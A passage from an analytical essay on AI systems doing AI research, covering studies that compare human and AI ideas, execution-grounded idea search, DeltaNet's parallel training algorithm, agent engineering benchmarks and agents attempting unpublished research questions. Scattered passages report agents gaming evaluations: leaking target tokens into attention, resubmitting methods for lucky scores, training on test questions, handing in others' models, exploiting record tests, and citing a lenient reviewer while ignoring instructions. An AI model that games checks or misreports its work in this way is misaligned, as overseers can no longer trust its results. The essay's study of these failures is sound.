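| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas led on every score before they were built and trailed on all of them afterwards. Neither group scored well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' form, an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major AI conference, and 6 is just above the acceptance threshold.

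### Why only one of the differences is significant

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures (p = 0.003 for effectiveness). The human ideas' lead after execution is not significant on any measure if each idea counts once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviewers read each paper, and their opinions of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. Counting each idea once is therefore safer, though 43 ideas are too few to settle whether the lead is real.

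Si, Hashimoto and Yang explain the clearer result for the drops by noting that subtraction removes differences in quality between ideas. That would be true if the ideas that looked good also tended to turn out well. When two sets of scores have the same spread, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only if their correlation is above 0.5, and the highest correlation in the study is 0.21. A simpler explanation is that the difference in drops adds two leads together, the AI ideas' lead before execution and the human ideas' lead after it. For effectiveness:

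(6.003 − 4.833) + (4.782 − 4.125) = 1.170 + 0.657 = 1.827

Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from the AI ideas' higher initial scores. The study is therefore strong evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

The low correlations may matter more than either comparison. Experts' scores for a description hardly predicted how the idea would score once built, whether a person or an AI had written it. For AI ideas, descriptions rated more exciting tended to produce papers rated less exciting (r = −0.32), though with 24 ideas this could be chance.

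### What reviewers saw only after execution

Reviewers who read only the descriptions had to guess the results, and many assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that the verdict on an AI-generated idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the ideas were executed, almost all reviewers considered the measured performance, which was often disappointing. For instance, an AI-generated idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

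Reviewers of the finished projects also complained about missing comparisons with established methods, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements. These faults had been there from the start, but reviewers had almost entirely overlooked them in the descriptions.

Some AI ideas had looked good because they proposed work that was too expensive to carry out. One impressed its first reviewers by proposing that native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. The participant who built it replaced those raters with a language model, and a later reviewer cited the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Participants made the same substitution in six AI ideas and no human ones. But these substitutions explain little of the overall result, because without those six ideas, the AI ideas' average drop in effectiveness is slightly larger, at 1.92 points.

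### How far the result applies

One limitation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. A second is that the ideas were about prompting. A new architecture also has to run fast and work at scale, as MiniMax's experience with attention layers showed, so an idea that sounds good on paper can fail in more ways. But people who build architectures can measure loss directly and depend less on reviewers' opinions. The size of the gap for architectures is unknown.

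Twenty-three of the 66 people who started did not finish. According to Si, Hashimoto and Yang, one had an idea too vague to build and the others left for personal reasons. But a participant with a hopeless idea has more reason to leave, and if that happened more often in one group, the finished projects would make that group's ideas look better than they were. The people who built AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. Poorer work probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' lower scores, though, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

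The most artificial rule let participants change datasets, metrics and the wording of prompts but not the proposed method. Without it, the study would also have tested the participants' own ideas. But researchers seldom keep a method fixed while they work on it. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstruct eight projects and find that in each, the decisive change to the idea came from a specific result or paper. In one project, on turning tables into text with only a few hundred examples, the researchers noticed that a network could learn to copy words from so little data but not to write fluently. They kept the copying part of an existing design and replaced the rest with a pretrained language model.

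The Stanford study therefore tested the ideas as first written. Participants free to revise them might have rescued some, and it is hard to say which group would have gained more. Revisions are also hard to judge from the text alone. Li and Chen compared 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of an untested rewrite and the version that the researchers had carried out. In ten pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred the untested rewrite.

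### The range of human and AI ideas

Scoring ideas one at a time can also miss a lack of variety. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers.

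| | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across kinds of motivation | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Evenness here is normalised entropy, −(1/log₂ 7) Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of ideas in each of the seven categories. It is 1 if all categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one.

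In one-sentence summaries of the ideas, the main verb was "integrate" for 34.2 per cent of those from two of the models and 2.4 per cent of the human ones. It was "replace" for 0.9 per cent of those two models' ideas and 9.1 per cent of the human ones. Longer reasoning strengthened the tendency to combine in both models on which the team tested it. With Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent. ASI-Arch's finalists also fit this pattern, as they add familiar paths and gates to DeltaNet.

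The task itself may encourage models to propose combining papers, because it gives them several and asks them to find a gap between them. The researchers tried other wordings and found the same preference, but the models still started from a handful of papers. A bigger problem is that the human ideas came from published work, after experiments, revisions and peer review, while the AI ideas were first drafts. A project that began as "combine A and B" may well have ended as "replace the part of A that failed", so some of the variety in the human ideas probably came from doing the research.

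*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with research that people later published. Agents based on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A language model checked how much of each 2026 paper's content, from its problem to its research plan, appeared in the most similar proposals. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 18 per cent of the human papers' overlap with one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approach.

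Matching later papers is a doubtful sign that a proposed idea is good. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) scored 5.95 per cent on matching in one setting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) never scored above 2.32 per cent. The newer model's proposals are unlikely to be worse, and vague proposals may match more papers.

Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to rate AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed furthest on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are finding good ideas that people have overlooked. But the experts were again predicting success from descriptions, and in the Stanford study such predictions were almost worthless.

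### Letting experiments select the ideas

If forecasts are this poor, the alternative is to build every idea, which Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes changes in plain language. A coding model then writes ten versions of the edit to the baseline code and tries up to twice to repair any that do not apply. The system runs the code with the first edit that applies and returns a score.

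The team tested ideas on two problems. The pre-training problem was to cut the time a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a given loss. To keep the experiments comparable, the search trained a model with each idea for 25 minutes and scored its final loss. The post-training problem was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a small mathematics model. The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. The first round used only new ideas. Later rounds mixed new ideas with variants of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the share of variants grew over time.

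| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The 68.8 per cent accuracy is the best that students in a Stanford course achieved on the same assignment. The machine's 0.6-point lead over them means little, because the search picked its winner from hundreds of ideas on the same validation set used for the final score. The 2.1 minutes comes from a public leaderboard on which experts compete to train this model quickly, and their best entry was more than nine times as fast as the machine's.

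In the winning post-training entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that GRPO worked better on this problem without two of its standard components, and then tuned the settings. The best pre-training entry, from Claude Opus 4.5, widened some layers, added skip connections, averaged parameters from different points in training, and adjusted many settings. Together these changes lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141. The paper also lists several of the model's architectural ideas that the system tested one at a time, such as a learned scale for each attention head. These reached losses between 3.239 and 3.252, so each accounts for at most a small part of the gain.

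For all three models the team used, changes to the algorithm or architecture scored below the baseline on average, on both problems. Feedback from experiments therefore helped largely by filtering out bad ideas. It also did more than filter, since a search with GPT-5 beat the same number of ideas generated without feedback. But only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while the other two models soon stopped improving.

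A good idea can also fail in execution because of coding errors. When Sonnet coded its own post-training ideas, 84 per cent of them ran, but only 42 per cent ran when GPT-5 coded them. Opus proposed a layer that mixes in information from the previous two or three tokens, much like the "canon layer" that a researcher had published in 2025, but the system failed to build it.

### Better ideas or better scores

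Si, Yang and colleagues also used the results to train the model that proposes ideas. An idea that failed to run got a reward of zero, so the average reward was c·s, where c is the share of ideas that run and s is their average score. A safe idea that always runs and leaves accuracy at the baseline of 0.48 would get a reward of 0.48. An ambitious idea that runs one time in ten and then reaches 0.70 would get only 0.07 on average, even though most researchers would prefer it.

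The model learned to favor safe ideas. On the pre-training problem, 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and by the end of training 119 were. The average reward rose without any increase in the best reward. Adding a bonus for variety brought no clear improvement in early tests.

Some proposals raised the score without improving the model. During development, the system repeatedly proposed attention changes that let the network see the tokens it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. They did not test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data, so their results cannot show how much of the gain is specific to the metric.

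Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did run such tests, on a different kind of problem. Groups of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce one type of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a small language model. Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so the overall score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

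For all ten types of behaviour, the best-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervisors produced. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. In some of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

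The same study includes 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had contributed one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They also caution that the agents' score is biased upwards, since it is the best of about 150 noisy results. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Experts' untested ideas often fail too, and much of the agents' advantage may come from being allowed to try again.

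When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Feedback from execution can produce ideas that work beyond the test, but only if the test is too broad for a narrow trick to pass. For architectures, such a test would have to predict how a design behaves at full size, and Qwen's developers still don't have one that takes little compute.

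## Implementation and the engineers who do it

Participants in the Stanford study spent about 100 hours on each idea, and those ideas only changed how to prompt a finished model. A new architecture takes more work. Its code has to be correct and fast, and the architecture has to fit in the chips' memory, stay stable in a larger model, split across many chips, and work with every other choice in the training run. DeltaNet, the linear attention layer that ASI-Arch started from, had most of these problems, and it only became practical to train three years later, with a new algorithm.

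### Why DeltaNet was slow

The rule behind DeltaNet dates from 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff used it to adjust simple learning circuits. In 2021 Schlag and colleagues made it the update rule for the memory of a linear attention layer. The layer beat ordinary linear attention in small tests, but their training code processed text one token at a time, and it wasn't clear how to train a large model that way. In 2024 Yang, Wang and colleagues found an algorithm that gives the same result while processing many tokens at once (*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*).

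The trouble lies in what the layer writes to its memory. In ordinary linear attention, each token adds its value under its key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

If what a token adds to the memory doesn't depend on what the memory already holds, a program can compute all the additions together. DeltaNet's corrections do depend on the memory's contents, so the update for token 500 requires the result of the update for token 499, and so on back to the start. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of operations at once and has special units, called tensor cores, that multiply whole blocks of numbers, so a long chain of small updates leaves most of the chip idle.

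Engineers already had a way around this problem for ordinary linear attention. Processing L tokens one at a time, with vectors of width d, takes about L·d² operations. Comparing all pairs of tokens at once takes more, L²·d + L·d², but is often much faster because the GPU can do it in a few large multiplications. MiniMax's operation counts overstated the gain from its new attention layer, and relying on such counts here would have led engineers to choose the wrong method.

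The usual compromise is to cut the text into chunks of C tokens, typically 64 or 128. The program compares pairs of tokens within each chunk and passes only the memory matrix from one chunk to the next. This takes L·C·d + L·d² operations and L/C sequential steps, so with chunks of 64, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 64 steps instead of 4,096. Yang and colleagues wanted a chunked method for DeltaNet too.

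### The parallel algorithm

They began by giving the correction its own symbol, uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ). The memory is then the sum of all the products uᵢkᵢᵀ, which makes DeltaNet ordinary linear attention with u in place of v. If a program had all the u's in advance, the old fast method would work unchanged. Putting the sum in place of Sₜ₋₁ gives a formula for them:

uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ (kᵢ·kₜ)), summed over all earlier tokens i

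If two tokens share the same key, of length 1, and are both written at full strength (β = 1), then u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂ − v₁. The memory ends up with v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) = v₂ under that key, so the new value replaces the old one. Ordinary linear attention would have stored their sum, v₁ + v₂.

The formula contains only vectors, so the program no longer has to build the memory matrix at every token, which saves a lot of space. With a width of 128, the matrix has 16,384 numbers and the vector has 128. A model with 16 attention heads in each of 24 layers would need about 52 gigabytes to keep every matrix for one text of 4,096 tokens, at two bytes per number. A standard H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

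But each u still depends on all earlier ones, and computing them for a whole text takes a number of operations that grows with L². So Yang and colleagues cut the text into chunks here too. The corrections inside a chunk depend on the memory S at its start, which the program doesn't have until it has finished the earlier chunks. They got round this by computing two sets of vectors for each chunk. One set, U, holds the corrections the chunk would make if the memory were empty at its start. The other, W, comes from the same formula with the keys in place of the values, and it accounts for the memory that was really there. The memory at the start of the next chunk is

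S′ = S + (U − W·Sᵀ)ᵀ K

where U, W and K hold the chunk's vectors as rows. Since U and W don't involve S, the GPU can compute them for all chunks at the same time. Only this last update has to go in order.

That leaves a chain of 64 or 128 dependent steps inside each chunk. The chain is a set of linear equations in which each unknown depends only on earlier ones:

(I + A) U = diag(β) V

The entry of A in row t and column i is βₜ(kₜ·kᵢ) if i comes before t, and zero otherwise, so the equations are easy to solve row by row from the top. One solution serves for both U and W, and almost everything else is matrix multiplication, which suits the tensor cores. Yang and colleagues took the compact formula and the rearrangement of the equations from numerical linear algebra. Their contribution was recognizing that both could be applied to a neural network layer.

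They also had to reject plausible alternatives. One method processes the whole text in parallel, but it requires inverting a matrix, and the computation for that grows with the cube of the text's length. Another, a "parallel scan", needs very few sequential steps but brings back the full matrix for every token, and moving those matrices around the chip would take too long.

The team then wrote GPU kernels that save memory by recomputing the states during the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each parameter. Their speed advantage over the token-by-token version grew with text length and head width. The comparison was fair because the team's own token-by-token kernel was already twice as fast as the original.

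### From a fast layer to a working model

A fast implementation is no use if training becomes unstable. At each token, the rule multiplies what the memory holds in the direction of the key by 1 − β‖k‖². For a key of length 1, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and old content fades. If ‖k‖² were 3 and β were 1, the factor would be −2, so each further write under the same key would double the size of the leftover content, and the values would soon grow out of control. The code therefore has to rescale every key. Schlag and colleagues had divided each key by the sum of its entries' absolute values, and Yang and colleagues divided by its Euclidean length instead. Most people who saw this change in the code would have taken it for a detail, but in a model of 340 million parameters it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.12 to 28.03. ASI-Arch's best finalist lowered perplexity by about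 one point relative to DeltaNet on the same kind of test. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because a worse starting point is easier to improve.

The layer also had to fit the rest of the network. Yang and colleagues put it into a standard transformer in place of attention, kept the number of parameters about the same, and added a short convolution.

DeltaNet was better than GLA, another linear design, at extracting facts from documents at 340 million parameters, but worse at 1.3 billion, because its memory had grown less than GLA's as the models got larger. On one of these tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet scored 17.2 per cent, against 22.3 for GLA and 27.4 for an ordinary transformer. Replacing two of its layers with full attention raised its score to 29.8. At 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the pure DeltaNet model averaged 59.8 per cent on common benchmarks,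 compared with 62.3 for a transformer trained in the same way.

Yang and colleagues measured training speed on a single H100. A large run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and engineers have to divide the work among them. They can give each GPU different texts, split each large matrix over several GPUs, or split one long text. Splitting a text brings back DeltaNet's old problem, since the GPU with the second half needs the memory matrix from the GPU with the first half. Every such exchange takes time and can introduce errors. Hugging Face's damaging bug in SmolLM3 was in code that divides work among GPUs.

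### How well agents do engineering with a fixed score

Some of this work is easy to check. A new kernel should return the same numbers as the slow version, and engineers can time both to measure the gain. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a task of this type. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

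These figures show a large improvement between models, but they don't mean Claude is 13 times as good as an engineer. A person reaches a fourfold speed-up in a working day, which is not the most a person could achieve. The possible gain also depends on how wasteful the starting code is. If 98 per cent of its running time is avoidable, anyone who removes all the waste makes it 50 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a speed-up of real training. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's evaluation of automated AI research runs on ordinary processors. If that refers to this test, the test involves no GPU kernels and no splitting of work across GPUs.

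Public tests give a broader picture. An early one, RE-Bench, has seven research-engineering problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, designed them to compare agents with human experts under time limits. Later tests give agents longer tasks and let them choose more of the method.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a small base model, which had learned only to predict text, and asked it to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had ten hours on one H100 and access to the web, but no starting code or data. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 jobs. A later paper, *TrainExplorer* (2026), has scores for newer agents. The table gives averages over the four models, in per cent:

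| Benchmark | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Makers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
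| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The last column shows results for the versions that the models' makers trained to follow instructions. The weighted average gives more weight to benchmarks where this training improves scores less, so GPQA counts about three times as much as BFCL.

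The base models' low scores make the agents' gains look larger than they were. On GPQA, random guessing would get 25 per cent, but the base models got 8.5 because they often failed to answer in the required format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they averaged 18.1 over the seven benchmarks. The models trained by Opus 4.6 scored not far above 18.1, while those trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored twice that, so Sol must have taught them more than the answer format.

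The comparison with the makers' versions is unfair to both sides. Makers can spend thousands of GPU-hours on this stage, but they want a model that is good at many tasks, while each agent aimed at a single benchmark. The agents did best on function calls, where the correct output is precisely defined, and were furthest behind on creative writing.

Rank and colleagues also published a log of one job, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write short programs. The agent collected 203,178 examples and started a run that would have taken nearly 15 hours, according to the progress bar, in a job limited to ten. The run stopped after almost six hours, 38 per cent complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, and found that a missing configuration file was blocking the evaluation. After a second run, the model scored 37.3 per cent, up from zero on a first small check.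 The agent's repairs were competent, but a careful engineer would have estimated the running time first. Some other agents cheated by training on the test questions or handing in a model that someone else had already trained. A language model checked for cheating, and any run it caught received only the base model's score.

*TrainExplorer* traces many of the agents' weaknesses to bad experimental habits. Agents tend to stay with their first method, and they often change the data and the training settings in the same run. The paper's system supplies a library of over 300 research papers and lets an agent change only one component at a time, as human researchers do in ablations. With the open model GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0, against 31.7 for the same model in Claude Code, a general coding tool. In a smaller test on one base model, removing the one-change rule lowered the score from 37.8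 to 34.2. These results come from the system's developers.

### The speedrun

The contest that supplied the human record for Si, Yang and colleagues' pre-training problem has a second track, in which entrants train the same 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into parameter adjustments) and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks in May, completing about 10,000 runs and using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus needed 2,930, or 2 per cent fewer.

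Prime Intellect then ran a stricter test, giving 18 models a baseline of 3,290 steps and no internet access, so they could not look up other people's entries. By then the claimed human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent. GPT-5.5, which had beaten the human record in May, closed 8 per cent. It had about one day instead of two weeks, but the difference also suggests how much the earlier agents relied on published work.

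Most of the models found similar ideas, and the results depended on how well each model tested them. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful normalisation because of scaling bugs in its own code. The better agents measured how much the loss varied between identical runs. In 42 runs, they found that even repeating a run from the same random starting point gives a slightly different loss, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. That variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent that compares two recipes from the same starting point can detect smaller gains with the same computing time.

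None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also kept the best of several attempts for most models, and it is not strongly convinced that the winning recipes would help in real training. METR (2026) counts four records on the contest's main track between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit both an AI agent and a person, and calls the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". Specialist teams had built all four agents for this type of work. In a later note, METR (2026) warns that such results are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes.

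### Tuning and new methods

The speedrun rewards tuning as much as invention. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. Each of its 140 tasks lets an agent change one component, such as an attention block or a training objective, and locks the shared training settings and the evaluation code. Where an agent can alter the model itself, a parameter limit stops it from winning by making the model bigger. The researchers first rebuilt at least three strong human methods inside each task and checked that these reproduced their published results.

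For each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. A task's score is the geometric mean over at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. An agent whose method scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.4, below the best human method, although the ordinary average would be 0.57. Lyu and colleagues found that agents were still far from reliably beating human methods and were clearly better at tuning than at inventing methods that work across settings. More computing time or background material did not remove the difference. The strongest models in the full test, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the speedrun's leaders, so the difference may have narrowed since.

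Developing DeltaNet's parallel algorithm falls between these two kinds of task. It suits an agent well because the agent can check a new version's output against the slow version's and measure its speed. The mathematical techniques were also already in the literature. But someone first had to pick a neglected layer and suspect that a faster method existed. None of these benchmarks tests for that, because each one specifies the problem in advance.

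### What engineers still do

Agents also do a lot of engineering outside benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the research itself failed. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computer cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

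One success like this doesn't show how often agents fail. Anthropic reports that on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. Another Claude model graded the sessions, counting a success only if Claude had clearly done the job without needing corrections. Such a grader can miss faults in code that runs, like those in Li's collision experiments. The tasks people gave Claude may also have changed over those six months.

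OpenAI counts a task differently, as a success even if a person stepped in, and over half of its successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The two companies' figures therefore do not contradict each other and should not be used to rank them. OpenAI's figure is more useful for understanding how people and agents divide the work. An intervention could be anything from a one-line hint to a change of plan, but someone has to watch the agent closely enough to notice that it needs one.

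Engineers also write the specification, which has become more demanding as agents have improved. Earlier agents in Prime Intellect's experiments had ended runs too soon and exploited the statistical test for a record. The company responded with a rulebook, fixed random seeds that agents could not change, and a requirement that the average of eight runs beat the target by a set margin. A human colleague would have understood most of these rules without a document, but an agent may exploit any gap in the specification and report the outcome as a result.

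Engineers are also responsible for the outcome. If a faulty layer goes into the main run, the company may lose weeks of work on thousands of GPUs, and whoever approved the layer has to explain why.

### Review as the new bottleneck

Reviewing code has not sped up as much as writing it. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, human review has become a bottleneck. If agents triple the amount of code and reviewers read at the same speed, two thirds of it has to wait or go in with less scrutiny. The amount of code is also growing outside AI companies. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which received about a billion changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

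Silent faults make model code especially hard to review. DeltaNet with the old normalisation trains without an error message but produces a worse model. A reviewer can check a kernel against a slow reference version in minutes, but someone has to train a model to check whether a change to the normalisation is harmless.

Anthropic has also given part of this job to Claude, which now reviews proposed changes before they go in. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is a real gain, because human engineers had missed those bugs. But the test covered a product, not training runs, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms. When Claude reviews code it wrote, it may also miss the same errors it missed while writing.

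### AI designs in released models

Neither Anthropic's essay nor OpenAI's post names an AI-proposed architecture that went into a released model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies with the most capable models publish little about their designs. The nearest claim is about post-training rather than architecture design. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

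A machine-designed layer would have to go through everything that DeltaNet did, and ASI-Arch's finalists would start at a disadvantage because they train more slowly than DeltaNet. Methods from small experiments can still end up in large models. Muon, an optimizer that a person introduced in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun, has since been used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

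## Choosing problems and judging results

Most methods that do well in a small experiment never reach a large model, and someone has to decide which ones deserve a larger test. Research judgment, often called "research taste", is the ability to make such decisions well, including which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A person can lack it and still have many ideas or write perfect code for an uninformative experiment. MiniMax's team used judgment when it doubted sliding-window attention's good scores on standard tests and tested it on longer texts.

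Choosing among ideas is harder when they are easy to generate. According to Anthropic, employees who work with its strongest models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Researchers make some choices, such as what to read, before any experiment. Zhong and colleagues found that their agents' reading matched human researchers' reading at about 26 per cent of the human level, only a little better than their ideas did. Neither telling the agents how crowded each direction was nor running up to 17 times as many agents did much to close the gap. Researchers also need judgment after the first results come in, and a test of that judgment has to cover a whole project.

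### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their test a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The "Personas" paper examined whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers could each control by changing the model's parameters. The "TabPFN" paper concerned networks that make predictions from tables of data. These networks can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy drops and that makes use of a distinctive property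 of these networks.

The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different companies. Claude had $3,000 of model credits, extra credits for GPUs, and web access. It could send drafts to a separate agent that saw only the paper and a review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable final version, but gave no advice on the research questions.

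| Authors' scores | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired crashing GPU machines, used hundreds of GPU-hours and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents had sensible ideas and could implement them, but they made little progress on either question.

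### Five failure modes

The agents misjudged how much evidence a claim needs. The TabPFN agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside the network, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that the network's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead proposed an alarm that used only the network's predictions, which Nguyen thought repeated published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

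The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful", although psychology has established lists of traits. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well just by learning those words.

The agents were also bad at backtracking. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was negative. If a small test detects a real effect only 40 per cent of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one failed test will discard 60 per cent of its good ideas. If it starts with the most ambitious ones, it will lose those first. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 100-plus hours. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled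 on a method after five.

The agents gave up on hypotheses too quickly and stayed with weak papers for too long, in both cases because they misjudged how much a result should change the plan.

The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The two agents it reviewed responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment or a new approach. Both cited the most lenient outside tool's favourable verdict in their final reports.

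They managed their resources badly too. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a full review. Each agent had been given a paid review, but only one used it. Both also ignored rules about how long to explore, which they had acknowledged early on.

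Better software could probably fix some of this, for example by counting pages or restarting an agent that stops too early. The misjudged evidence and the failure to start again look harder to fix this way. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. It made broad changes based on a single run, much as the agents had done.

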